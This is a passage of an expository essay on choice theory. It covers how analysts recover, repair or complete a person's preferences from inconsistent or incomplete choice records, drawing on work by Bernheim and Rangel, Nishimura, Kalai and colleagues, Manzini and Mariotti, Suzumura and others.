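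Their recovery theorem needs a stricter condition than the original. Within each choice situation, the probability density must be at least as high for better bundles as for worse ones, and any choices concentrated on single points or lines must be optimal. A shopper who usually buys her best bundle and otherwise picks at random from the whole budget satisfies this. So does one who follows a continuous version of the logit model, in which better bundles are more likely but never certain. A default option may pull a shopper's choices in one direction, as long as such effects only change the densities and average out across the ways of presenting the same budget.

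But a more sensible shopper can fail the condition if she always spends her whole budget and sometimes slips to a random point on the budget line. The line has no volume, so the theorem requires every bundle she chooses on it to be optimal. For a single budget, the best-fitting preference then ranks all the bundles on the line equally, whatever she really wants. Lu and Netzer can fix this case by treating her as choosing only the amount of the first good, since the money left over determines the amount of the second.

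The same fix fails for a buyer of insurance whose aversion to risk varies randomly around its true level. The index implies that she is indifferent between all the bundles she chose if it is applied to both goods, and makes her look at least as averse to risk as she was in her most cautious choice if it is applied to only one. The analyst has to know how the mistakes arise before trusting the recovered preference.

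### Keeping only what the choices agree on

Welfare economists who don't want to guess which choices are mistakes have proposed keeping only the rankings on which a person's choices agree. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rank x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available. They hold that choices can guide a judgment about someone's welfare simply because she made them, and they do not assume that a true preference lies behind the choices.

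Their relation has no cycles if the record covers every finite menu. Suppose it ranked x above y, y above z and z above x. She must choose something from {x, y, z}, but whatever she chooses, the menu contains an option that ranks above it, which contradicts the definition. The same argument works for longer cycles. The relation also never ranks anything in a menu above an option that she chose from it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that every other relation with this property makes fewer distinctions.

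It need not be transitive, however. In the example with x, y and z, she never chose z when y was available, or x when z was available, so y ranks above z and z above x. But she chose x from {x, y} and y from {x, y, z}, so x and y are unranked relative to each other. We can still recommend y from the full menu, because it is the only option with nothing ranked above it.

Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, starts from a revealed preference relation that covers every pair but may contain cycles. If someone sometimes chooses one option and sometimes the other, he treats them as equal. He then ranks x at least as high as y if two conditions hold for every option z:

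- if z ≿ x, then z ≿ y
- if y ≿ z, then x ≿ z

The transitive core ranks x at least as high as y only when x does at least as well as y against every third option. It is always transitive but may leave some pairs unranked. Nishimura proves that it is the only rule satisfying six axioms. One requires that the rule never add a preference that the choices did not reveal, and another that it keep every preference that is not part of a cycle.

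Comparing each of two options with a third can reveal a difference between them that a person doesn't notice directly. Suppose she likes sweeter coffee but notices only differences of two lumps or more. She is indifferent between three lumps and two. But she prefers three lumps to one and is indifferent between two and one, so the transitive core ranks three above two. Nishimura proves that, for a smooth range of options, the transitive core recovers the whole underlying order if the range is wide enough compared with the smallest noticeable difference.

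The transitive core is much more cautious about mistakes than minimal repair. Suppose ten options are numbered from worst to best, and a person's preferences between them are all correct except that she prefers option 1 to option 10. The transitive core keeps the order of options 2 to 9 but leaves 1 and 10 unranked against every other option, so one mistake leaves 17 of the 45 pairs unranked. Minimal repair would reverse the mistaken preference and recover the complete order.

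Longer records can make both methods less informative. If she has even a tiny chance of choosing each option in each menu, she will eventually choose every option from every menu at least once. Bernheim and Rangel's relation would then rank nothing, and the transitive core would rank everything as equal. Bernheim and Rangel accept that their relation can be very coarse when choices conflict severely. They propose leaving out choices in which the person misunderstood what was available. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look the wrong way before stepping into the street, which doesn't show that they want to be hit by a car. But someone has to decide which choices to leave out, so the method still depends partly on a judgment about what counts as a mistake. Nishimura's method requires a revealed preference for every pair of options, and he shows that no rule satisfies all six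 axioms once some pairs may be missing.

### Three answers from one record

Applied to the same four menus, the methods give these rankings:

| Method | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Swaps index | x over y, y over z, x over z |
| Bernheim and Rangel's relation | y over z, z over x; x and y unranked |
| Transitive core | y over x; z unranked against both |

The swaps index ranks x above z, although she chose z every time she faced just those two. Ranking z above x would contradict either her choices of x over y or her choices of y over z, and each of these makes up 40% of the record. Using the index means assuming that a larger number of choices about other pairs can outweigh all her choices between x and z.

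The shares in this example, however, reflect how often she faced each menu, not how reliably she chose from it. In a record of 100 choices, she would have taken z over x ten times out of ten. If she preferred x and made independent mistakes less than half the time, the probability of that would be below one in a thousand. Had she faced all four menus equally often, the order y, z, x would have won, contradicting a quarter of her choices compared with half for x, y, z. It wins whenever each of the two rarer menus makes up more than a sixth of the record. Whoever decides how often to present each menu can therefore change which option ranks first, without any change in how she chooses.

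Bernheim and Rangel's relation does not use these frequencies. It ranks two options using only the menus that contain both, and a single contrary choice cancels the ranking. So 10% of the record is enough to keep z above x, while a different 10% cancels the ranking of x above y.

Nishimura's transitive core also ignores frequencies, but it turns the conflict between x and y into a tie and then uses z to break it. Since y beats z and z beats x, y ranks above x. This ranking depends on including her choice from the full menu in the revealed preference. If the method used only the choices from pairs, it would start from a plain cycle and rank none of the three options. Bernheim and Rangel's relation would then be the cycle itself, because it is guaranteed to be free of cycles only when the record includes a choice from the full menu.

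## Explaining context-dependent choices with several orderings

Someone can choose sensibly from every menu and still fit no single ordering, but the methods that look for the closest ordering treat every choice that doesn't fit it as a mistake. In a 1957 example from R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a restaurant customer takes chicken when the options are steak and chicken, but takes steak when the menu also has frog's legs. He doesn't want frog's legs, but their presence suggests that the kitchen is good enough to cook a steak well.

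Two orderings account for all his choices. When frog's legs are off the menu, he ranks chicken above steak. When they are on it, he ranks steak first, then chicken, then frog's legs.

### As few orderings as possible

Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, turn the example into a general method. They look for the smallest number K of linear orders, which they call rationales, such that the option chosen from each menu is the best one available under at least one of the orders. If K is 1, the choices are consistent in the usual sense. Without a limit on K, the method could explain any record of choices, because a set of orders in which each option comes first once always fits.

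In fact N options never need more than N − 1 orderings. Pick any option b that the person did not choose from the full menu. For each other option a, write down an ordering that puts a first and b second. These N − 1 orderings explain every choice:

- If she chose an option other than b, the ordering that starts with that option explains it.
- If she chose b, the menu was not the full one, so it lacked some option x. In the ordering that starts with x and then b, b is the best option available.

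With three options, two orderings are therefore always enough. There are 24 possible ways to choose from the three pairs and the full menu. One ordering explains 6 of them, and two orderings explain the other 18. So fitting two orderings to the restaurant customer's choices doesn't support the story about the kitchen. His choices would support it if he had chosen among many dishes, and one ordering fitted every menu with frog's legs while another fitted every menu without them.

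Kalai and colleagues also prove that, as N grows, the share of possible choice patterns that fit fewer than N − 1 orderings approaches zero. Suppose 18 orderings could explain someone's choices among 20 options. At least two options, a and b, come first in none of those orderings. One of them, say a, ranks above b in at most nine. If a menu contains a, b and the top options of those nine orderings, a is not the best option on it in any of the 18. There are at least 512 such menus, and someone who chose at random would almost certainly take a from one of them, which the 18 orderings could not explain. Their bound implies that fewer than 0.2% of all patterns with 20 options fit 18 orderings or fewer.

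Fitting choices with N − 1 orderings therefore explains nothing, because that many orderings can fit any choices. A small K is informative, since two or three orderings would almost never fit arbitrary choices. But this assumes a record of the choice from every possible menu, and 20 options form more than a million menus. Real records are far shorter, so a few orderings can fit them more easily, even if the choices are arbitrary.

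### What the number of orderings misses

The number of orderings needed to explain someone's choices need not match the number of motives behind them. Suppose a shopper buys the most ethical product if it is ethical enough, and otherwise the cheapest. She has two motives, but one ordering explains her choices. It ranks the sufficiently ethical products first, from most to least ethical, and then the rest from cheapest to most expensive. If she instead buys the most ethical product if it costs $50 or less, and otherwise the cheapest, explaining her choices can require two orderings.

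Simple habits can also require many orderings. Someone who always chooses the second-best option by some ranking needs log₂ N orderings, rounded up. Take a diner who always orders the second-cheapest wine. For four wines at $20, $25, $30 and $35, these two orderings explain every choice she makes:

- $25, $20, $35, $30
- $30, $35, $20, $25

Neither ordering resembles anything a person might think about wine, and a list of 1,000 wines would require ten such orderings. The intuitive explanation is that she expects the cheapest wine on any list to be undrinkable. Kalai and colleagues give this explanation and point out that their method can't find it because it uses only the choices. They would add a known motive to the description of the options, even when a few orderings fit the choices. They recommend counting orderings mainly when nothing else is known about the person.

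### Finding the orderings

We can find which menus can share an ordering by drawing an arrow from menu A to menu B whenever the person rejected in B the option she chose from A. An ordering that explains both choices must then rank her choice from B above her choice from A. So a group of menus fits one ordering exactly when the arrows within the group form no loop. This method keeps all the choices and sorts the menus into as few loop-free groups as possible, whereas minimal repair deletes comparisons until no loops remain.

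In *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior*, Apesteguia and Ballester (2007) prove that finding the smallest number of groups is NP-complete when the record can cover any collection of menus, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every record. If the record covers every menu, trying all sets of orderings takes quasi-polynomial time, which grows somewhat faster than a polynomial in the length of the record. But the length of such a record doubles with each new option, so the search still quickly becomes slow as options are added.

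The smallest set of orderings is also rarely unique. Kopylov (2019), in *Minimal Rationalizations*, cites a proof that it is unique only when a single ordering suffices, or in a special case with two exactly opposite orderings. He also objects that the method doesn't specify when each ordering applies. In the restaurant example we can describe when each applies in a few words, but two orderings could fit another record of choices only if we switch between them from menu to menu in no recognisable pattern.

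### Rules for which ordering decides

Bhardwaj and LiCalzi (2026) add such a rule in *Choice via Dual Ownership*, which studies choices in which one of two preference relations "owns" each menu. The two relations may belong to different people, such as a parent and child, or to one person in different moods.

Under one of their rules, one preference decides from small menus and the other from larger ones. Once adding options has switched the decision to the second preference, adding more never switches it back. The restaurant customer follows this rule, because adding dishes never removes frog's legs. Choices fit the rule exactly when, as options are successively removed from any menu, whether or not the person chose them, at most one removal makes her abandon a choice that is still available. This excludes someone who takes steak over chicken, switches to chicken when fish is added, and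 returns to steak when lamb is added. Two orderings could explain all three choices if no rule governed when each applied.

Another rule uses one ordering to choose from every pair and a second ordering to choose from some of the larger menus. Choices from pairs then can't form a cycle, and they reveal the first ordering completely. Only choices from larger menus can reveal the second ordering, and they may not reveal all of it.

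Under a third rule, two experts with different favorites choose the one that the other expert ranks higher, or accept both if there is a tie. Even a complete record of their choices may not be enough to work out each expert's ranking. Suppose both experts prefer any film to any book, but disagree about which of two films is better and which of two books is better. We can't tell from the choices whether the expert who prefers the first film also prefers the first book.

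### Criteria applied in a fixed order

People often narrow down a menu before they choose. Manzini and Mariotti (2007), in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice*, model this with a fixed list of criteria, or rationales, each of which may leave some pairs of options unranked. The person drops every option that another available option beats on the first criterion. She then applies the next criterion to the remaining options, and continues until one is left.

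Applying two criteria in sequence can produce a cycle of choices. Suppose she first drops C if B is available, then picks the best remaining option according to the ordering C, A, B, from best to worst. She chooses A over B and C over A because of the ordering, and B over C because of the first criterion. When all three are available, she drops C and chooses A.

Manzini and Mariotti prove that two criteria explain a complete record exactly when it meets two conditions. The first, Expansion, requires that if she chooses x from each of two menus, she also chooses it from the two combined. The second, a weakened form of consistency, requires that if she chooses x over y as a pair and x from some larger menu that includes y, she never chooses y from any menu between that pair and the larger menu.

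The restaurant customer violates Expansion because he chooses chicken over steak and would choose chicken over frog's legs, but takes steak from the full menu. Adding more criteria can't explain this. The first criterion that compares chicken with steak must favor chicken, or he wouldn't choose chicken from that pair, and the same is true for frog's legs. Steak and frog's legs are therefore each eliminated before they could eliminate chicken. Under any list of criteria, an option that is chosen from every pair is also chosen from the full menu.

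Conversely, two criteria can produce choices that no two orderings explain, as Bhardwaj and LiCalzi show with five options. Suppose someone ranks apartment 1 above 2 above 3, and likes D and E less than all three. But she drops 1 if E is available, and drops both 1 and 2 if D is. From 1, 2 and 3 she takes 1. If E is added she takes 2, and if D is added as well she takes 3. Under a single ordering, the best option in a menu stays best when other options are removed, so each of these three choices needs its own ordering.

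Tversky's lexicographic semiorder is a special case in which each criterion scores the options and ignores differences below a threshold. *Choice by lexicographic semiorders* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2009) extends it from pairs to larger menus. For example, a person choosing among Tversky's five gambles, a to e, might compare chances of winning first and prizes second, but notice a difference in chances only between a and e. Offered all five, she drops a because e has a noticeably better chance of winning, then takes b, which has the largest remaining prize. Offered only a and b, she picks a. Her choices from pairs form a cycle, but the procedure still gives a definite choice from every menu.

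For finitely many options, requiring thresholds does not reduce the range of choices that can be explained. Manzini and Mariotti prove that any choices that come from a list of criteria without internal cycles also come from a lexicographic semiorder, even one that rates options only as good, neutral or bad on each dimension. Their test, Reducibility, requires that for every collection of menus there are two options x and y such that, whenever x is available, removing y leaves the choice unchanged. The restaurant pattern fails this test too.

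### Selves that vote

In all these models, a single ordering or criterion decides at each step, but a person may instead weigh her motives against each other. For example, a voter may always pick the median candidate on a left-right scale. With 100 candidates, the method of Kalai and colleagues needs more than 40 orderings to explain her choices. They suggest that a better explanation is that she tries to balance two opposed motives.

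*Reason-based choice*, by de Clippel and Eliaz, models context-dependent choice as a bargain between two selves, each with its own ordering. They compare each option's lower position in the two orderings and choose the option for which it is highest. If one self ranks the options from left to right and the other from right to left, they choose the median. The same rule explains why adding an inferior option can help a similar but better one. Suppose the first self ranks x above y and the second ranks y above x. Now add x′, which both rank below x but the first ranks above y. The first self now ranks y last, while neither ranks x last, so they choose x.

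Green and Hojman (2015), in *Monotonic Aggregation of Preferences and the Rationalization of Choice Functions*, allow any number of weighted preferences and combine them by a voting rule. The rule must be monotonic, meaning that the winning option still wins if some of the preferences rank it higher. In their example, someone dividing a dollar can keep all of it, give away a quarter or give away half. A selfish preference ranks these options in that order, and a generous one in reverse.

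Suppose the selfish preference has a weight of 0.6 and the generous one 0.4. The selfish preference then decides every choice between two options. In the full menu, suppose an option earns 1 point for ranking first under a preference, 0.7 for ranking second and 0 for ranking last, multiplied by that preference's weight. Keeping everything scores 0.6, giving away a quarter scores 0.7 and giving away half scores 0.4, so the compromise wins. If second place earned only 0.5 points, keeping everything would win.

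Without a limit on the number of preferences, the model rules out no pattern of choices. Green and Hojman prove that almost every monotonic rule can produce any pattern, given suitable preferences and weights. *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models* (Ambrus and Rozen, 2015) reaches a similar conclusion for selves with utility functions. Even if the researcher knows exactly how the selves' preferences combine, the choices typically can't refute the model unless the number of selves is limited. In a 2012 working paper, Ambrus and Rozen put the number of selves needed, under an assumption about scale, at no more than five for each "mistake" in the choices.

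Limiting the number to two makes a large difference. With three options and two preferences, the heavier preference wins every pair, so the choices from pairs can't form a cycle. The option it ranks last can't win the full menu either, because the option it ranks first always does better. The models can be compared by the patterns they allow with three options:

| Model | Cycle in the pairs | Second-best by the pairs chosen from the full menu | Worst by the pairs chosen from the full menu |
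|---|---|---|---|
| Two orderings, no rule for when each applies | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| One ordering for all pairs, another for larger menus | Excluded | Allowed | Allowed |
| Criteria in a fixed order | Allowed | Excluded | Excluded |
| Two selves, monotonic vote | Excluded | Allowed | Excluded |
| Any number of selves, almost any monotonic vote | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The restaurant customer belongs in the middle column of patterns. Green and Hojman report that experiments have found all three patterns, though the last has been harder to find, and evidence for stable cycles is thin except in specially designed gambles. An analyst who picks one of the more restrictive models is therefore guessing how this particular person decides.

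### From several orderings to one utility function

Combining the orderings into one ranking requires more information than they contain. In voting theory, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining two or more people's preferences over three or more options satisfies five conditions that all seem plausible (*Social Choice Theory*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). One condition is that the collective ranking of two options depends only on how the individuals rank those two. The theorem also applies to one person's several orderings.

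Conflicting orderings can be combined using strengths of preference. Suppose the selfish preference gives keeping everything, giving away a quarter and giving away half utilities of 10, 8 and 0, while the generous one gives them 0, 7 and 10. With equal weights, the averages are 5, 7.5 and 5, so the compromise of giving away a quarter is best. If both preferences instead give the compromise a utility of 3, its average falls to 3 and it becomes the worst option, although neither ordering has changed. The result also depends on the weights. In the first case, a weight of 0.9 on the selfish preference makes keeping everything best. The averages are meaningful only if the two utility scales share a unit. The record of choices is a poor source for the weights because how often each ordering decides depends, as with the swaps index, on which menus the person faces.

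A weighted average also loses the original explanation of context-dependent choices. It gives each option one fixed number, so it can't reproduce a customer's switch from chicken to steak when the menu changes. Ambrus and Rozen's model of several selves can, but only because the way it combines the selves' utilities depends on the menu.

Averaging would be the wrong repair for this customer anyway, because his two orderings don't express conflicting values. He likes a good steak best and a bad one least, and he learns about the kitchen from the menu. If we describe the options as "steak from a kitchen that serves frog's legs" and "steak from a kitchen that may not be good", one utility function fits all his choices without weights. The person dividing a dollar has a real conflict between motives, so combining them requires weights and some basis for choosing those weights.

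### The case for keeping several

Some philosophers and economists see no need to settle every conflict before choosing. *Weak Pseudo-Rationalizability* (Stewart, 2020) draws on Amartya Sen and Isaac Levi. Sen denies that reasoned choice requires a complete ranking. Levi held that a person with unresolved values may use any ranking she considers permissible, so an option is acceptable if it is best under at least one of those rankings. The analyst then reports the set of acceptable options without inventing weights the person never had. Levi applied the same idea to sets of utility functions.

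A set of orderings contains more information than the rankings they share. The selfish and generous orderings agree on nothing, so if we kept only what they share, no option would beat any other and all three would be acceptable. On Levi's rule, only keeping everything and giving away half are acceptable, because the compromise is best under neither ordering. This may seem perverse, since many people would choose the compromise. Levi's answer is that a weighting of the two values can itself be permissible. An equal weighting makes the compromise best if its utilities are 8 and 7, but no weighting does if they are 3 and 3. Strengths of preference therefore matter even to someone who keeps several orderings instead of combining them into one.

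Choices that follow Levi's rule satisfy Axiom α, which requires that an option acceptable in one menu stay acceptable when other options are removed. The restaurant customer violates it, since steak is acceptable only while frog's legs are on the menu. The rule therefore suits conflicts of value better than menus that provide information. Alcantud, Cantone and colleagues (2023), in *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by pluralist ballots*, consider stricter versions, in which an option needs the support of more than a given share of the person's "voters". Their voters can have any preferences, even cyclical ones, and a person may accept several options or none. They prove that every threshold allows exactly the choices that satisfy Axiom α, so this axiom alone cannot show whether an option needed one supporter or a majority.

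Levi's rule also makes the orderings easier to recover if we observe every option a person finds acceptable, not just the one they take. Kopylov shows that if two orderings explain such a record, they are the only possible pair in at least 95% of cases, and that choices from menus of up to three options are enough to find them. Since people usually take one option at a time, he infers which options are acceptable from how often they choose each. Suppose a commuter takes a taxi 50% of the time, a blue bus 30% and a red bus 20%. If an option counts as acceptable when its share is at least 25%, two orderings are enough, one with the taxi first and the other with the blue bus first. If the analyst lowers the threshold to 15%, the red bus also becomes acceptable, and explaining the choices requires a third ordering.

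## Filling gaps in an ordering: the extension theorems

A person who keeps several orderings, as Levi allowed, may leave some pairs of options unranked, but sometimes she needs to rank them. Demuynck, in *Binary Extensions and Choice Theory*, imagines a castaway who starves because he can't choose between chicken and coconut. Filling a gap, unlike breaking a cycle, doesn't require overruling a stated preference. The analyst looks for a completion, a complete ordering that keeps every ranking the person has given and adds the missing ones.

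### One comparison at a time

Strict preferences form a partial order if they are transitive and never rank a pair both ways. Szpilrajn's *Sur l'extension de l'ordre partiel* (1930) proved that every partial order can be extended to a linear order.

For a finite set of options, the proof is also a method for completing the ordering. We pick any unranked pair, x and y, and put x above y. By transitivity, x and everything above it must now rank above y and everything below it, so we add those comparisons too. This can't create a cycle, because any cycle would have to use the new comparison. The old comparisons would then already lead from y to x, so by transitivity y would already rank above x, which contradicts the pair being unranked. Each step ranks at least one new pair and keeps all the existing rankings, so the process ends with a linear order.

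Suppose someone prefers a to b and a to c, and has never compared a fourth option, d, with anything. She has ranked two of the six pairs. If the analyst puts d above a, then d also goes above b and c, and only b and c remain unranked against each other. If the analyst instead puts b above d, then a also goes above d, but c remains unranked against both b and d.

With infinitely many options, this process may never finish. The usual proof uses the set of all partial orders that keep the person's rankings. If some of them form a growing series, each containing the one before, their union is also in the set. Zorn's lemma, a principle of set theory, then guarantees that at least one partial order in the set cannot be enlarged. It has no gaps, because the step above would enlarge any partial order with a gap.

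Zorn's lemma is equivalent to the axiom of choice, the axiom that one member can be selected from each set in any collection of non-empty sets, even without a rule for selecting it. If the options come in a numbered list, the analyst has a rule, which is to go through the pairs in turn and put the earlier option first wherever there is still a gap. Without a list, the proof needs some form of the axiom. For example, the options might be infinitely many pairs of identical socks, with no sock ranked above any other. A linear order of all the socks would select the higher-ranked one from each pair, but the other standard axioms of set theory don't guarantee that such a selection exists. The theorem is not constructive, as *Generalizations of Szpilrajn's Theorem in economic and game theories* (2017) notes, so a completion may exist that nobody can describe.

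### The boundary between gaps and cycles

Real records also contain ties, and they often lack comparisons that transitivity would imply. In 1976 the economist Kotaro Suzumura found exactly which records have a completion, meaning here a complete and transitive ordering that may contain ties but keeps every strict preference strict. Bossert and Suzumura (2009), in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*, call his condition consistency. No cycle may contain a strict preference:

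if x₀ ≿ x₁ ≿ … ≿ xₖ, then xₖ ≻ x₀ does not hold.

The condition is necessary because a completion is transitive. If a chain runs from x₀ down to xₖ, the completion has to rank x₀ at least as high as xₖ, so it can't keep xₖ strictly above x₀. The condition is also sufficient. Adding every comparison that a chain implies makes the record transitive, and if the condition holds, this never adds the reverse of a strict preference, so the larger record keeps everything the person said. Szpilrajn's method, which also works with ties, then fills the remaining gaps. An analyst can check the condition quickly by following the chains, even when a minimal repair would take too long to compute.

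Ties can rule out a completion even when there is no cycle of strict preferences. Take the coffee drinker who is indifferent between three lumps of sugar and two, and between two and one, but prefers three to one. No completion preserves all three judgments. A dealer could also exploit her, since she would swap three lumps for two and two for one at no charge, then pay to get three back. If the analyst instead records the pairs she can't tell apart as gaps, her only recorded preference is for three lumps over one, and three linear orders fit it. So whether her preferences need repair depends on whether the analyst treats "I can't taste the difference" as a tie or a gap.

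An analyst can extend a record to a complete and transitive ordering without contradicting anything the person said if and only if the record meets Suzumura's condition. Bossert, in *Suzumura‐consistent relations*, calls this a "clear and unambiguous dividing line". Chains of preferences determine how to fill some gaps, but nothing in a strict cycle determines which comparison to give up. Once the analyst has removed a feedback arc set, only gaps remain to be filled.

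Even when the existing rankings allow only one way to fill a gap, the result can be controversial. *A Characterization of Consistent Collective Choice Rules* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2006) gives an example with a four-member committee that ranks one option above another if at least three members prefer it. Two members rank x over y over z, one ranks z over x over y, and one ranks y over z over x. The committee therefore ranks x above y and y above z, but the vote between x and z is tied at two to two. Every completion puts x above z, although half the members prefer z. With four members, this voting rule always meets Suzumura's condition when there are three options, but it can produce a cycle when there are four.

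### Completions with further properties

When the options are bundles of goods, an analyst may want the completion to be monotonic, so that a bundle with at least as much of every good as another ranks at least as high. Another common requirement is convexity, which means that if several bundles each rank at least as high as a bundle b, so does any mixture of them.

Demuynck shows that a record can have completions but no convex one. To put numbers on his example, let b be five apples and two pears. Someone ranks eight apples at least as high as b, and eight pears at least as high as b, but strictly prefers b to four of each. These preferences contain no cycle, so completions exist. But four of each is an equal mixture of eight apples and eight pears, so in a convex ordering it would have to rank at least as high as b.

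His general theorem extends Suzumura's condition to such cases. If R is the record, and F(R) is the record plus every comparison that the desired properties imply, then R has a completion with those properties exactly when F(R) does not contain the reverse of any strict preference in R. If transitivity is the only desired property, this is Suzumura's theorem.

The proof requires each implied comparison to follow from a finite number of recorded ones. If a record contains all its implications but still has gaps, at least one gap must be fillable without conflict. Demuynck verifies these conditions for transitivity combined with convexity or monotonicity and, with Luc Lauwers, for the independence axiom. The analyst has to work out the implications of convexity and transitivity together, since adding first one set and then the other can miss some. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2025) proposes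 conditions for convexity that are easy to test on observed choices.

These properties narrow the possible completions, but they are the analyst's assumptions. Someone who would enjoy a week by the sea or a week in the mountains may dislike splitting the week between them. If she has never been asked about splitting it, the analyst cannot tell from her recorded choices that convexity is wrong for her.

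A person's choices may not show that her preferences have gaps. *An Algebraic Approach to Revealed Preference* (2021) proves, within a framework that covers several classical theories, that if some preference relation with the required properties fits the data, then so does a complete one. If the relation must also be transitive, the proof needs a mild extra assumption. An analyst who wants to know whether the person's preferences are complete therefore needs evidence beyond such choices.

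### When a completion has a utility function

For a finite record, the counting method described earlier gives every completion a utility function. For an infinite numbered list, the count is weighted so that the nth option has a weight of 1/2ⁿ, and each option's utility is the total weight of the options ranked no higher than it.

If the options form a continuum, there may be no utility function. Suppose each option combines an amount of money x with an amount of free time y, where both can be any number from 0 to 1. In the lexicographic order, a person always prefers more money and, when the money is equal, more free time. If this order had a utility function u, then for each x there would be a rational number between u(x, 0) and u(x, 1). These rational numbers would all be different, because any option with more money has a higher utility than every option with less. But there are more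 real numbers between 0 and 1 than rational numbers, so no such function exists.

A complete and transitive ordering has a utility function exactly when some countable set of options, meaning one that can be written as a numbered list, contains an option z with x ≿ z ≿ y for every pair x ≻ y. In the 1950s Gerard Debreu showed that continuous preferences over ordinary bundles of goods have a utility function. Continuity rules out sudden jumps in preference, such as those in a lexicographic order where any gain in money, however small, outweighs any loss of free time.

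Whether a utility function exists can therefore depend on which completion the analyst picks. Suppose a person has said only that she prefers an option if it has more of one good and no less of the other. One completion ranks options by x + y, where x and y are the amounts of the two goods, with ties where the sums are equal, so x + y is a utility function for it. The lexicographic order also preserves all her stated preferences but has no utility function.

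### Which completion to choose

The theorems leave this choice open. Citing Szpilrajn's proof, Dushnik and Miller (1941), in *Partially Ordered Sets*, note that if x and y are unranked, some linear order that keeps the person's rankings puts x above y, and another puts y above x. They conclude that a partial order is the intersection of its linear extensions, which are its completions without ties. The only comparisons all these completions share are the ones the person had already made, so looking for agreement among them can't fill any gaps.

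Duggan (1999) derives this result and several others from a single theorem in *A general extension theorem for binary relations*. According to *Compatible extensions and consistent closures* (2017), his theorem also covers Suzumura's. Bossert (1999) gives a short proof of the corresponding result for rankings with ties.

Kenneth Arrow observed that if a person has ranked none of the options in a group against each other, any ordering of the group is part of some completion. In the example with a, b, c and d, all six orders of b, c and d are possible. Suzumura later extended this result to records that are not transitive. *Order Extension and Szpilrajn's Extension Theorem* (Zeller and Stevens, 2019) gives a computer-checked proof of his version. Some gaps, however, constrain each other. The analyst may put b above d, or d above a, but not both, because a would then rank below b. *Conditional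 ordering extensions* (Alcantud, 2008) solves the problem of completing an ordering so that it also respects a finite list of further comparisons.

A few orderings are often enough to represent all the gaps. The orders d, a, b, c and a, c, b, d have only two rankings in common, a above b and a above c, so together they reproduce the example exactly. Dushnik and Miller call the smallest number of linear orders that does this the dimension of the partial order, and they prove that it can be arbitrarily large. Suppose someone is offered an apple, a pear, a plum and the three possible pairs of these fruits. If they rank each pair above the two fruits in it and make no other comparisons, three orderings are needed.

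### Averaging the completions

Since every completion without ties is compatible with what the person said, an analyst might average all of them. The example has eight:

| Completion | Position of a | Position of b | Position of c | Position of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d, a, b, c | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| a, d, b, c | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| a, b, d, c | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| a, b, c, d | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| d, a, c, b | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
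| a, d, c, b | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| a, c, d, b | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| a, c, b, d | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| **Average** | **1.25** | **3.125** | **3.125** | **2.5** |

The average ranks a first, d second, and b and c tied for third. An option the person has never compared with anything always gets the middle position, which here is above b and c because each has lost a comparison.

The same averaging can also produce utilities. Suppose the analyst repeatedly draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each option and discards every set of numbers that contradicts the person's rankings. In the remaining sets, a averages 0.75, d averages 0.5, and b and c each average 0.375. These averages don't measure the person's cardinal utilities, because the differences between them come from drawing the numbers evenly between 0 and 1, and she has said nothing about how much better a is.

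Averaging also assumes that all eight completions are equally likely, so option a comes first with probability 3/4. Tossing a fair coin for each gap is another seemingly neutral method, but its result depends on the order of the tosses. If the analyst tosses between a and d first, a has a 1/2 chance of coming first. If the analyst tosses between d and b, then d and c, then d and a, option a comes first unless d wins all three tosses, so its chance is 7/8.

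The ranking also depends on which options are listed. Suppose we add b⁺, which is b with a five-cent discount, and the person prefers a to b⁺ and b⁺ to b. There are now 15 completions, with these average positions: a 1.2, b⁺ 2.8, d 3, c 3.6 and b 4.4. The discount has moved b⁺ ahead of d, and b has fallen behind c, although she has said nothing new about how b compares with c or d. The calculation uses only the order of b⁺ and b, not the fact that they are almost the same.

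Equal weights are easiest to defend when she would discover the missing ranking by thinking longer and the analyst has no idea what it is. The average is then a guess that her later answers can correct. If she has no ranking to discover, the average doesn't estimate anything, and reporting b and c as level wrongly implies that she is indifferent between them.

Counting completions soon becomes impractical, because the number of possible orders grows quickly and no general formula gives how many of them the existing rankings rule out. No known fast method works in every case. In 1991 Graham Brightwell and Peter Winkler proved that counting the linear extensions of a partial order is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

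Analysts can instead estimate the average positions by sampling. They start from any completion and repeatedly pick two neighboring options at random. If the person has ranked that pair, the analysts leave it alone. Otherwise, they toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two. After enough steps, every completion is almost equally likely, and the number of steps needed grows only polynomially with the number of options.

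For a single decision, asking the person one more question may be more useful than taking any average. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who knows that she prefers one option to all the others doesn't need to rank the others. In the four-option example, only a and d can come first. If she can say which she prefers, the analyst can recommend that option and leave the other gaps open.

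## Filling gaps when the options are gambles, and the case for leaving them

A person who can't rank two options may still have firm preferences between gambles, and these limit how an analyst can fill the gaps in her ranking. Expected utility theory still works without the completeness axiom, but it then represents her preferences with a set of utility functions instead of one.

Robert Aumann dropped the completeness axiom in 1962 because he thought it inaccurate as a description of people and hard to accept even as an ideal. He showed that, with the other axioms and a suitable form of continuity, there is still a utility function that gives X a higher expected utility than Y whenever the person prefers X to Y. But any single function also ranks the pairs she left unranked, so we can't tell from it which pairs those were.

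In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that a set of functions can. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, build on their theorem. If preferences between gambles satisfy transitivity, independence and a form of continuity, there is a set W of utility functions such that

X ≿ Y exactly when the expected utility of X is at least that of Y under every function in W.

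A gap appears wherever two functions in the set disagree about which of two gambles is better. A function may also rate two gambles as equal even though the person strictly prefers one. Gorno (2017), in *A strict expected multi-utility theorem*, shows that the set can always be chosen to avoid such ties, so that every function in it is one of Aumann's kind.

### Two functions and three gambles

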